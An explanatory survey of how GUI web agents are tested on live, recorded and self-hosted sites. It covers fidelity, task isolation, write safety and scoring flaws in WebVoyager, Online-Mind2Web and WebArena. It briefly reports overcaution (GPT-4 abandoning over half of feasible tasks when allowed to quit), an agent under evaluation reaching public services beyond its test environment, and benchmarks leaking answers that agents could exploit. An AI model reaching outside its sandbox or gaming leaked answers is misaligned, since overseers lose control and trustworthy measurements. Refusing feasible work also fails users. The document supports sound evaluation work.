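# Simulated and archived web environments for testing GUI agents: fidelity, task isolation and write safety

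## What a test environment for a GUI agent has to provide

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates websites and desktop programs through the graphical user interface meant for people. It takes in a screen or page, and it clicks, types and scrolls. Developers build these agents to fill in forms, compare prices, book travel or use office software. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. To run a benchmark, testers can send the agent to live public websites that other people are using at the same time, replay a recording of a real site, or run a working site or a whole computer of their own.

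A live site provides the most realistic test, but it changes from week to week, it may block automated visitors, and any order the agent places there is real. A site that the testers run themselves stays the same from test to test, but someone has to build it, and it may not behave like the site it imitates.

### The agent's loop and the parts of a benchmark

An agent works in a loop. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that replays recorded websites, describes a step in which the agent receives the goal, an observation of the current page, the list of available actions and a history of its earlier observations and decisions, and uses them to predict the next action. A program carries out that action in the browser, the page changes, and the loop repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.

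An agent can observe a page as a screenshot, as HTML (the code from which the browser builds the page) or as an accessibility tree, which is a shorter outline of the page's links, buttons and text. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of test sites that researchers host themselves, offers all three. Its short list of actions covers clicking, hovering, typing, pressing keys, scrolling, and handling tabs and addresses.

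Zhou and colleagues define the environment as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O and a transition function T: S × A → S, which gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action. The state includes everything the site stores, while an observation includes only what shows on the page. In WebArena, T is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. A tester on a live site cannot count on this, because other customers, the site's staff and the clock also change the state. The tester also cannot read most of that state.

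A benchmark adds a task and an evaluator to the environment. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse et al., 2024) describes BrowserGym, a software framework that gives many web benchmarks a common interface and defines the task and evaluator with two short functions. The setup function opens the starting page, logs in, creates any data the task needs and returns the goal in words. The validate function runs after every action and returns a score and a flag that indicates whether to end the run. The paper's toy example opens a search engine, asks in which year Einstein was born, and gives the point if the agent's message contains "1879". The success rate is the share of tasks that the evaluator marks as passed.

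Most tasks are harder to grade. For questions, an evaluator can require an exact answer, look for certain words, or use a language model to judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. For tasks that change something, WebArena's evaluators check the final URL, the content of a page or the site's database. WebArena Verified, a corrected edition, also checks the requests that the browser sent. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out a drawback of checking requests: an agent can fail even though it brought the site into the right state, because it sent a different request from the expected one. When a program cannot grade a task, a person or a language model reads the record of the run.

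Evaluators sometimes give badly wrong scores. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned nothing on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that includes some deliberately impossible airline tasks. The agent scored 38%, ahead of one running on GPT-4o, because the evaluator counted its empty responses as correct refusals. For checks on stored data, they advise testers to accept every state that a successful run could produce and to also check the parts of the site that should not have changed.

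### Browser, server and recording

When someone opens a page or submits a form, the browser sends a request to the site's server. The request contains an address, a method and sometimes a body with further data, according to *Client-server overview* in MDN, Mozilla's documentation for web developers. The browser uses the GET method to retrieve data and the POST method to submit it, for example to change the name on a user profile. On most larger sites, the server then gets data from its database, puts it into a template and returns the finished page.

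A write operation is an action that changes stored data, such as placing an order, making a booking or changing an account setting. By convention, a GET request never triggers one, but MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that the web server cannot enforce this and only the site's own program can honour it. Sites also use POST for plain lookups and advertising trackers, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in the traffic logs for *ClawBench*, a benchmark on live sites. A tester therefore cannot tell an order from a harmless request by the HTTP method alone.

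Other behaviour happens in the browser without contacting the server. Along with the page, the server sends JavaScript programs that can open a menu, turn a calendar to the next month or reject a phone number that is too short. On many sites, the server now sends an almost empty skeleton first, and the JavaScript then fetches the content in further requests and assembles the page. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) examines the problems this change causes for web archives.

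A recording captures the traffic between browser and server, usually in a WARC file, a standard web archive format. The Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* lists eight WARC record types, of which the request and the response matter most here. During replay, a small program takes the server's place, looks up each request the browser makes and returns the stored response.

The recording includes the site's JavaScript, which runs again in replay, so menus open and calendars change months as they did on the real site. It does not include the server's program or database, only the responses the server sent during recording. A browser request with no matching response in the recording results in a cache miss. Archive-It, a web archiving service, warns its users that forms and search boxes will generally not work in replay, and *making websites archivable with javascript* (2023),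 a web archivist's post, explains that search needs the back-end database. Even repeating a click made during recording can cause a miss. Some sites put timestamps, random numbers or session identifiers into their addresses, as Srivastava and colleagues note, so the same click can produce a new address each time.

### Fidelity, isolation, write safety and extensibility

Visual fidelity is how closely what the agent sees matches the real site. Functional fidelity is how closely the environment's responses to actions match the real site's. An environment can have one without the other. *WebHarbor* (2026), a project that rebuilds real sites as local copies, warns that a convincing copy may lack correct search, booking or payment logic. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *WebAnything*, a system that automates such rebuilding. They write that likeness to the source determines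 what an agent can observe, while working interactions determine what it can do. A recording tends to reproduce a site's appearance well but its behavior only partly. A generic open-source shop may work perfectly but not resemble any shop the agent will encounter.

Task isolation means that each run starts from the same state and that no run affects another. Testers usually reset the environment between runs, but a reset can happen before the previous run's writes have finished. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed agent actions against a small local service that applied each write 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds after it was due. In each pair of runs, the first requested a write and the second started with fresh task data on the same service. In all 150 pairs with a delay, the late write replaced the value used to score the second run, so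 a successful run was scored as a failure. This happened in none of 200 pairs when each run had its own storage keys, or when the testers waited for the write to finish before resetting and checking the service. Delay also affected the first run's score, because an evaluator that checked immediately recorded a failure for every delayed write, though all of them later succeeded.

Casheekar and Tangirala introduced the delays deliberately, so their counts don't measure how often this problem occurs in real benchmarks. They also reviewed the public documentation of ten benchmarks, including WebArena. The documentation for eight explicitly describes how data is reset or kept between runs, but for six it doesn't cover what happens to unfinished operations when a run ends, which suggests that few testers have ruled the problem out.

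Parallel runs raise the same problem more obviously, because two agents on one server see each other's edits. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues could generally run up to 20 tasks at once on a laptop, but only two to four on WebArena, where some tasks would disrupt others by changing the site. Giving every run its own copy of the server removes the conflict but adds memory use and start-up time.

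The environment also needs to keep the expected answers from the agent. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a programming benchmark that left correct results in the graphics card's memory, where the agent's code could read them. A website can reveal the answer more simply. If the only lamp in a rebuilt shop is the one that fits the task, the agent can choose it without comparing lamps. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that testers should close such shortcuts even when current agents do not take them, because a benchmark's validity should not depend on whether the agent does.

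Write safety means that the agent's write operations change nothing outside the test. It is separate from isolation. If testers on a live site cancel every booking after each run, the next agent may get a clean start, but the restaurant has still received the bookings.

Extensibility is how easily testers can add new sites and tasks. A live site takes no work to add, though its tasks go out of date. A replica, a working copy of a particular site, takes programming. Srivastava and colleagues claim that a new recorded environment needs only one more recording session. That is true of the environment, but someone must still write or check a goal and an evaluator for every task, which they did by hand for their real sites.

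### Booking a table in four environments

Suppose a tester tells an agent to book a table for two on Friday. The agent opens a restaurant's page, picks Friday in the calendar, sets the party size, chooses a time, enters a name and a phone number, and presses "Confirm". The browser then sends a POST request with these details.

On the live site, the server checks that the time is still free, stores the booking and returns a confirmation. The restaurant is now holding a table that nobody will use, and the next run will have one fewer table available. The evaluator can check what a customer could see (the confirmation page, its URL and perhaps a list of bookings in the account), the agent's closing message and the requests the browser sent, but it cannot query the restaurant's database.

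In a recording, the calendar still works because its code runs in the browser. If the recorder also pressed "Confirm" with the same details, making a real booking, the replay program can return the stored confirmation. Otherwise the request is a cache miss and the agent gets an error. Neither case creates a new booking to check, but the evaluator can inspect the page in the browser to see whether the date field holds Friday and the party field holds two. The evaluators in WARC-Bench include one-line JavaScript tests of this sort. Recordings therefore suit shorter tasks, such as setting the date, better than complete transactions.

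On a replica, the request goes to a server that the testers run. The server stores the booking in a local database, and the agent can later find, change or cancel it. The evaluator can check the most in this setup, because it can query the database to see whether there is exactly one new booking, for the right day, party size and name, and whether anything else has changed. The testers then restore the database for the next run. They cannot tell from the database whether the real restaurant works the same way. If the restaurant requires a card deposit on Friday evenings and the replica does not, the test is easier than the real task.

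The fourth arrangement uses the live site and blocks the final request. The agent sees the real page and the tables currently available. A program watches the outgoing traffic, recognises the booking request, copies its contents and stops it before it reaches the server. The evaluator compares the day, party size and name in the copy with the task. It cannot find out whether the server would have accepted the booking, and the agent never gets a real confirmation to react to. Earlier requests still reach the server. If the site reserves a table for ten minutes as soon as a visitor picks a time, the test prevents customers from booking that table during those ten minutes.

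### Four routes to write safety

Testers can use a live site without building anything if they choose read-only tasks, such as finding out which restaurants have a table free on Friday. But nothing technical stops the agent from pressing "Confirm", so safety depends on the agent keeping to the task. The benchmark also provides little evidence of how well agents carry out bookings and purchases.

A recording gives much stronger protection because it has no server for the agent to change. This holds as long as the replay program never forwards a request to the real site when it has no recorded response.

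A local server lets writes succeed and keeps their effects on the testers' machines, but it protects outside systems only if those machines can't connect to them. That condition can fail. Casheekar and Tangirala cite an incident, described by OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026, in which an agent under evaluation used public services.

Request blocking stops only the requests that someone has identified in advance. Zhang and colleagues use this method and limit their guarantee to the final request that a person has marked for each task. They exclude tasks whose lasting effects they cannot prevent by blocking that one request.

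WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web use read-only tasks on live sites. World of Bits, Mind2Web and WARC-Bench use recordings. WebArena, OSWorld, REAL, TimeWarp, WebHarbor and WebAnything give the agent working sites or whole computers that the testers control. Weblica combines recorded sites with generated ones, and ClawBench uses live sites but blocks the final request.

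## WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web: testing on live sites

WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web are widely used benchmarks that run on live sites. An agent's score on them depends partly on the month of testing, the tester's network and the rules for counting failed runs.

### Choosing and judging the tasks

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent and a benchmark of the same name. The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights. One task asks for the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon. The researchers rewrote some tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier dataset of recorded websites, and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo as examples so it could write more. They checked about 100 of the generated tasks by hand and used those as further examples. They then confirmed that the remaining tasks rarely repeated each other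 and had answers on the site.

Only 22.3% of WebVoyager's tasks have a reference answer that the researchers considered stable even in the short term. The rest ask for things like current fares or allow many good answers. People therefore judged whether each run had succeeded by reviewing all its screenshots and actions. He et al. also tested GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, as the evaluator. On 300 tasks, it agreed with the human verdict 85.3% of the time when it saw all the screenshots and 75.3% when it saw only the last. An agent running on Claude 3 Opus scored 52.8% when GPT-4V was the evaluator and 61.6% when Claude 3 Opus was.

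By early 2025 several developers were reporting WebVoyager scores close to 90%. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, doubted that agents were that good and built Online-Mind2Web to test them. They drew 650 crowdsourced tasks at random from Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. The finished benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 sites: 167 kept from Mind2Web, 24 rewritten from it, 34 from an earlier live version called Mind2Web-Live, and 75 new ones. They left out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection. A task counts as easy if a person needed at most five steps (83 tasks), medium at six to ten (143) and hard at eleven or more (74).

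Online-Mind2Web's automatic evaluator, WebJudge, uses a language model in three steps. The model lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and then judges from those screenshots and the list of actions whether the run succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with human judgments on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's evaluation method using the same model.

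Much of that difference comes from the agent's closing message, which WebVoyager's evaluator reads and WebJudge ignores. In one run, Browser Use, an open-source agent, had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. It reported matches in Kenosha and Murrieta, neither of which is near Kentwood. An evaluator that relies on the message would pass such a run. But because WebJudge ignores the message, it can miss the error when an agent finds the right page and then reports the wrong figure.

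### Retesting agents that had scored well

Xue and colleagues ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web. Each agent started on the site named in the task and was told not to use Google Search, and at least two people judged every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four completed between 28.0% and 30.7%. Browser Use, one of the agents with a reported WebVoyager score close to 90%, completed 30.0%, slightly less than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

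This is good evidence that a high WebVoyager score does not carry over to other live sites, but weaker evidence of why, because the tasks, the sites, the evaluator and the rule on searching all changed at once. The step limits also differed between agents. The open-source agents SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E had to stop after 25 steps and Claude Computer Use 3.7 after 50, while Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots. A limit of 25 leaves little room for mistakes on a task that takes a person eleven steps or more.

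### Where the 51% figure comes from

Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent to see how many WebVoyager tasks require any real use of the site. It writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, but does nothing else on the site. In a manual evaluation, it solved 51% of 100 WebVoyager tasks spread across the 15 sites.

They claim in their introduction, based on this result, that such an agent can solve "up to 51%" of the tasks, but 51% isn't an upper limit. It is one agent's result on a sample, with a sampling error of roughly ten percentage points either way, and a better search agent might do better. The sample also includes tasks on Google Search, one of the 15 sites, where searching is the task itself. Even with a generous allowance for these points, an agent that can barely browse could still solve a large share of the benchmark.

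The same agent solved 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks, including nearly 50% of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. It solved the easy tasks about as often as WebVoyager's, so search works less well on the newer benchmark mainly because most of its tasks are longer.

### Site drift and bot detection

WebVoyager (He et al.) excludes sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA. Cambridge Dictionary, which it includes, has since become hard for agents to access. In *Back to Basics*, a study on training small web agents, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on the full benchmark. On Cambridge Dictionary, 93% of the 86 runs ended with the agent reporting a bot check, compared with at most 2.4% on each of the other 14 sites.

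*WebHarbor* reports much more decay. In its experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, and website changes had made 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues reported a much lower figure for blocking on Online-Mind2Web. They excluded sites where at least half of the runs ended at a bot check, which removed nine sites and their 20 tasks, about 7% of the 300. Their browser identified itself as ordinary desktop Chrome and did not reveal that it was automated. They also ran one task at a time on each site, with two minutes between tasks, because bot checks became more frequent as requests from one address added up. The 38% is therefore best read as a result for one team's setup rather than a fixed property of the benchmark.

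The waiting time also shows that tasks are not isolated. Traffic from one run can determine whether the site allows the next one, and the tester cannot reset the site's record of an IP address.

Estimates of outdated tasks vary as well. WebHarbor's 22% would be about 141 WebVoyager tasks, while the task list that Pham-Dinh and colleagues started from drops 48 as impossible. Dates may explain part of the gap, because one tester can count a hotel search for January 2024 as outdated while another moves the date forward and keeps the task. Pham-Dinh and colleagues moved the dates in 64 flight and hotel tasks forward by three years.

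The maintainers of Online-Mind2Web replace tasks that stop working, and try to keep the same site and a similar number of steps. Their log, on the *Online-Mind2Web* dataset page, lists 36 replacements on 3 November 2025 and ten more by 2 January 2026, together about 15% of the benchmark. Three of the six tasks they had updated in April 2025 needed another update that November. Replacing tasks keeps the benchmark usable, but agents tested a year apart will have done slightly different tasks.

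### How blocked runs change a score

A tester can count a blocked run as a failure or drop it. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, and an agent that is never blocked would solve 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, or 65% overall. If bot checks block 20 of the hard tasks, the agent solves 45 easy tasks and 12 of the 30 hard tasks it can still reach, 57 in all. Its score is 57% if the tester counts the blocked runs as failures, and 71% (57 of 80) if the tester drops them.

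Both scores differ from the agent's true success rate of 65%. Counting the blocked runs as failures penalizes the agent for tasks it never got to try. Dropping them makes the benchmark easier in this case, because the blocked sites had the harder tasks. If the 20 blocked tasks had been easy ones, dropping them would have given 59%.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues report one of their agents' scores with and without the excluded tasks. It scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on the 536 that remained after they removed blocked, impossible and outdated ones. On Online-Mind2Web, where they removed only 20 tasks, its score rose from 25.7% to 26.1%. They chose the exclusions by site or task text, not by whether an agent had solved the task, and used the same list for every agent in their main comparison. Those scores can therefore be compared fairly with each other, but not with scores on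 the full benchmarks. If testers instead drop individual runs, each agent is scored on its own set of tasks, and an agent that triggers bot checks by sending too many requests isn't penalized.

### The Emergence WebVoyager audit

Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, examined how much these choices had affected published scores. Two people independently reviewed all 643 WebVoyager tasks, and the team compared the methods behind eleven published results. Most of the team works at Emergence AI, whose Agent-E is one of the agents compared, so they have a stake in the findings. But most of the findings come from the task texts and the developers' own descriptions, which others can check.

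The audit identifies eleven shortcomings, five in the tasks and six in how people run and score them. WebVoyager starts the agent on a site but does not require it to stay there, so an agent that gets stuck can look for the answer elsewhere. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates. Others depend on the time of day, such as finding locksmiths that are "open now". About 15% of tasks ask for things like the men's 100-metre world record, which a language model may know without opening a page.

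The differences in scoring are larger. The table gives some of the results Akkil and colleagues compared. Skyvern and Convergence make web agents, and Project Mariner is Google DeepMind's agent.

| Agent | Tasks counted | Evaluator | Blocked runs | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | Failures | 73.2% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic, then people for failed runs | Unknown | 89% |
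| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic | Unknown | 85.8% |
| Convergence | 640 | Automatic, with a full human check | Unknown | 82% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown | Three people per task | Unknown | 83.5% |
| Operator | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 87% |

Browser Use's developers dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues judge many of them merely difficult. If all 55 had counted as failures, the score would have been about 81%. The developers also had people recheck the runs that the automatic evaluator had marked as failed or undecided, but not those it had passed, so the corrections could only raise the score. Skyvern's developers changed some tasks, including one that asked for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe, for which they accepted 4.5 stars. The tester's location also matters. Agent-E's testers worked from India, and ESPN's homepage shows or hides whole sports depending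 on the visitor's country.

The revised benchmark has 535 tasks. Each one names the site the agent must use, and a script sets dates relative to the day of the test, so a hotel stay might always begin 20 days later. A person may step in to solve a CAPTCHA. Testers may repeat a run after an outage or a block, but not after an agent error, which includes a crash of the agent's software. Akkil and colleagues also recommend using a US IP address, recording every run on video and having human evaluators apply written success criteria. Their annotators agreed on 95.9% of verdicts.

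Under these rules Operator scored 68.6%, against the 87% OpenAI had reported. It completed every task on Apple's site but 35% of those on Booking. Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, so the 18-point gap doesn't measure how much OpenAI's figure was inflated. Still, the audit shows that a difference of a few points between two developers' WebVoyager scores means very little.

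### Scores in 2026

Agents have improved a great deal since these studies. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, updated in August 2026, ranks an agent called Hark first on Online-Mind2Web, with 293 of 300 tasks (97.7%) completed by human evaluation. The best agent in Xue and colleagues' test completed 61.3%. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the official ranking, now leaves the human evaluation to an outside firm. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* lists a price of $3,500 for all 300 runs.

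Developers' own figures are also high. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists Browser Use at 97.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93.0%, but warns that the two used different evaluators. It lists an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.53%. That matches 258 successes out of 285 tasks but no whole number out of 300, so the count may exclude 15 tasks.

Wizwand's *Browser Use on WebVoyager* lists a WebVoyager score of 90.6% for an agent running on GPT-5 in April 2026. In tests by Princeton's HAL team, GPT-5 scored only 42.33% on Online-Mind2Web with one agent program and 32% with another, so the software that turns a model into an agent can evidently matter as much as the choice of model. HAL's *Online Mind2Web* ranking covers models from 2025 and has paused updates.

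An agent that bot checks kept out of 38% of the tasks could hardly score above 62%, yet Hark scored 97.7%. Either Hark's developers had far better access to the sites than the WebHarbor team, or the maintainers' replacements and the rules for blocked runs removed most of the problem.

### Write safety through the choice of tasks

Hongliang He and colleagues gave their agent only tasks that needed no login, and they monitored its runs for harmful actions. Nearly all WebVoyager tasks are requests for information. A few are worded as requests to act, such as one to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, but usually the agent is only meant to find one. Akkil and colleagues changed the verb to "find". An agent that took the original wording literally and had a way to pay could have made a real reservation.

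Online-Mind2Web has similar tasks, such as calculating a FedEx shipping rate, searching for infant pajamas under $40 and filtering a list of dermatologists by insurance plan. Some tasks do create content, such as making a meme on Imgur, but few would have effects that matter to anyone. Testers who want agents to attempt purchases or bookings on live sites need a way to block the final request, as ClawBench does.

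The high scores therefore cover searching, filtering, comparing and reading. They provide almost no evidence about whether an agent can log in, pay, cancel an order, respond to a declined card, or check that a change was saved before resubmitting it. For this reason, when WebHarbor rebuilt the Online-Mind2Web sites, it replaced the benchmark's tasks with new ones involving accounts, bookings and purchases.

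Some physical interactions are also missing. Pham-Dinh and colleagues used a language model to label the interactions required by 15,700 tasks from WebVoyager, Mind2Web and two other benchmarks. Only 0.3% of the 52,000 labels involved dragging, and none involved drawing, uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell. On their own test sites, which include such tasks, dragging and other gestures were the weakest skill for all ten agents, and no agent succeeded more than 24% of the time.

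## WebArena: open-source web applications filled with copied data

WebArena avoids the changing pages and bot checks of live sites by running its sites on the tester's own machines. Zhou and colleagues built these sites almost entirely from open-source programs, filled them with data copied mostly from public sites, and wrote 812 tasks for an agent to do there.

### The sites and their data

To decide which sites to include in WebArena, Zhou and colleagues sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories by purpose. The four main categories were online shopping, forums, software collaboration and content management. They set up one site for each and added a map, an encyclopedia, user manuals, a calculator and a scratchpad.

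| Site | Software | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Adobe Magento | About 90,000 products in over 300 categories, including Amazon data |
| Shop administration | Magento's admin portal | Sample data from Magento's official guide |
| Forum | Postmill | 127,390 posts and 661,781 users from 95 Reddit communities |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 repositories and over 1,000 accounts |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The northeastern United States |
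| Encyclopedia | Kiwix | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 |

The agent also gets accounts with a history. The shop customer has placed more than 35 orders over two years, the GitLab user maintains several popular projects, and the shop owner can change anything in the admin portal. This allows tasks such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo. On a live site, testers would need a real account with real purchases to set such a task.

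Each site runs in a Docker container, an isolated package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A container starts from a fixed template called an image. WebArena's images include each site's code and database, so every tester who downloads them starts with the same sites and data.

### Tasks and evaluators

The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill in, an average of 3.3 tasks per template. Some require the agent to answer a question, some to reach a certain page, and others to change something, such as a profile or a project's README file.

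For questions, the evaluator checks for an exact match or looks for the reference text within the answer ("must include"). When the wording can vary, as in a comparison of walking and driving times, it uses GPT-4 as a judge.

To score a task that changes a site's data, WebArena runs a short program that finds the relevant data and checks it for the required content. One task asks the agent to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. The program opens the latest post and checks that its URL belongs to the "nyc" forum and its text contains "a car in NYC". The agent can reach that result through any sequence of steps.

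Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the agent should report that they can't be done. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%.

### Functional fidelity without the familiar sites

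WebArena runs the real GitLab program, including its menus, permissions and error messages. If the agent enters an invalid value or tries to open a page it isn't allowed to see, the server responds as GitLab normally would, so the test designers didn't have to predict these mistakes.

WebArena's shop runs on Magento, which many real shops use but Amazon doesn't, so the agent finds Amazon products behind Magento's search, filters and checkout. Postmill resembles Reddit but is a separate program. WebArena therefore has high functional fidelity to the software it runs, but much lower visual and functional fidelity to the best-known sites in the same categories.

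The way testers connect and adjust the programs also affects fidelity. The shop and the admin portal have separate databases, so a customer's order never reaches the shop owner. For a later edition of the forum, the setup instructions in ServiceNow's *Environments* include a check that posting rate limits have been removed. Removing the limits makes testing easier, but an agent that posts too quickly will not learn that a real forum would stop it.

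The map is the weakest site. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a harder set of tasks for the same environment, reports that a search for "cafe near NYU" works but "Starbucks near NYU" doesn't, because the search accepts only types of place before "near". Results can also depend on which part of the map is visible. From April 2025, the map no longer showed search results, and several other users reported the same fault. Because the fault affected separate installations, the map seems to have relied on something outside the testers' machines.

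Miyai and colleagues also wrote 70 similar tasks for real websites. GPT-5 scored 48.3% on the WebArena sites and 31.4% on the real ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% and 24.3%, and GPT-4o scored 3.4% and 5.7%. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, which is some evidence that WebArena's sites test relevant skills. The drop for the two stronger models is harder to attribute to a sim-to-real gap because the tasks were different and many of the real sites blocked agents.

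### Switching off automatic login

WebArena normally loads a saved cookie into the browser, so the agent starts logged in. This removes a step that people often have to complete. *WebHarbor* measured the effect of skipping it by disabling automatic login and putting the username and password in the task description.

The team tested four versions of a small model on 226 WebArena tasks. Each version has about four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking is the original model. The two OpenWebRL models were trained further for web tasks, one on examples alone and the other on examples followed by practice on live sites. WebHarbor-4B was trained through practice on the team's replicas. The last column gives each drop as a number of tasks.

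| Model | Automatic login | No automatic login | Net loss of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 17.3% | 15.5% | 4 |
| OpenWebRL-4B-SFT | 26.1% | 21.2% | 11 |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 8 |
| WebHarbor-4B | 28.8% | 26.1% | 6 |

All four models did worse, by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, but the results for individual sites vary a lot. WebHarbor-4B solved one of 26 forum tasks, down from seven. On GitLab it solved 17 of 56, up from 14, although the tasks had become no easier. A change of three tasks can evidently happen by chance, so the differences between the models' losses mean little.

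The experiment suggests that automatic login makes WebArena slightly easier for small models. The experiment covers only the simplest kind of login, in which the agent has the password and types it into a form. Real sites may also require a CAPTCHA or a code sent to a phone.

### What one task leaves for the next

Changes that agents make to a WebArena site stay in its database until someone resets it. One of WebArena's example tasks is to delete the reviews written by a scammer called Yoke. After one agent does this, a second agent given the same task finds no reviews to delete. The second agent might report that the task is impossible and fail, or do nothing and pass if the evaluator only checks that the reviews are gone.

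Tasks can also interfere with each other. If an agent orders shampoo during one task, the date of the user's last shampoo purchase changes, but the evaluator for a question about that date still checks for the old one. Giving every agent the tasks in the same order doesn't solve this, because each agent makes different mistakes and leaves different data behind. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on an agent of the same name, lists this dependence between tasks among the main difficulties of using WebArena.

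A full reset deletes the container and starts a new one from the original image, which restores the original code, database and files. Any write that the old server had not finished disappears with it, which avoids the late writes that Casheekar and Tangirala produced in their experiment. The browser runs outside the container, so it also needs a fresh session.

Zhou and colleagues report that a reset takes between a few seconds and one minute, depending on the site. ServiceNow later gave about 30 seconds for the shop administration site but two to three minutes for the forum's first start, when the forum unpacks its data. At one minute each, resets before all 812 tasks would add about 13.5 hours to a test that runs one task at a time.

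Zhou and colleagues argue that many tasks need no reset because they only involve reading. But an agent looking for a price can still put the product in the cart or change a setting by mistake, and the tester won't know unless something checks for it. In the instructions published with their code, Zhou and colleagues tell testers to reset the sites after evaluating the 812 examples, not after each one.

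Srivastava and colleagues mark WebArena as lacking task isolation in the comparison table of their WARC-Bench paper. This is right for a tester who follows those instructions, since hundreds of tasks then share one database. But it is too harsh on the design, because the images have always allowed a tester to start every task from an identical site, although the tester has to wait for it.

Later tools make resets easier. ServiceNow, a business-software company, maintains WebArena-Verified, the corrected edition of the benchmark. According to ServiceNow's *Environment Control*, each container in this edition includes a small server that accepts a reset command over the network, so the testing program can reset a site without access to Docker. ServiceNow's troubleshooting notes mention a compressed copy of the database inside the container, from which a reset can restore the data. This reset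 leaves the container running, so the tester should still check that the previous task's writes have finished.

A reset command doesn't help with parallel runs on a shared site, because it would erase the work of every other agent there. Separate containers avoid this, but they required a lot of computing resources with the original images. According to ServiceNow's *Environments*, the original shop, admin portal, forum and GitLab images took up about 399 GB in total, and the reduced ones take up about 56 GB. *WEBSERV*, a system for training agents on many copies of a site at once, cut storage on WebArena's shop, admin and GitLab tasks by a factor of about 240 and start-up time by a factor of about five. With such tools, testers can run more than the two to four simultaneous tasks that Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues were limited to.

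### Real writes and the cost of another site

When an agent buys something in WebArena, Magento checks the order, stores it and adds it to the customer's history. The agent can then open the order and read its status. No one ships a product or charges a card, because the shop has no connection to a warehouse or a bank. Deleting a repository or insulting another forum user is also harmless.

As with any local server, this protection depends on the agent not reaching outside systems. WebArena's actions include opening any web address, so testers need to restrict the browser's network access.

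Adding a site to WebArena requires finding a suitable open-source program, importing realistic data, creating accounts with a history, packaging the site and writing the evaluators. Three members of the original team who knew JavaScript wrote the programs that check pages and stored data. There may be no suitable program to install for a service that runs on private software, such as an airline's booking system. WebArena still has six main sites, and its successor, WebArena-Infinity, uses coding agents to generate new ones.

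Adding tasks to the existing sites takes less work than building new ones, but it still takes time. Miyai and colleagues spent more than 300 hours on WebChoreArena's 532 tasks, or about 34 minutes per task.

Running everything locally has its own difficulties. *Web$hell* (2026), which presents an interface for web agents, leaves out 23 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data could not be downloaded. Miyai and colleagues could not test OpenAI's Operator because it failed to establish a secure connection to their WebArena sites.

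### Wrong answers and the WebArena-Verified audit

A stable site does not guarantee a correct score. *AgentOccam* (2024), a paper on a web agent, describes tasks that ask for a draft of an email to the shop owner through the contact form. The evaluator checks the form for the text, but capable agents tend to fail because they press "Submit", which empties the form. OpenAI instructed its own agent not to send such emails in WebArena, and Miyai and colleagues reused its instructions. This hint raises an agent's score without making the agent better at using a shopping site.

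Other reference answers are wrong. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) selected 165 WebArena tasks with different templates and corrected 39 of them, or 24%. One of these tasks was to find the customer with the fifth-highest number of orders, and the answer was corrected from Jane Doe to Matt Baker. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 tasks in the full benchmark.

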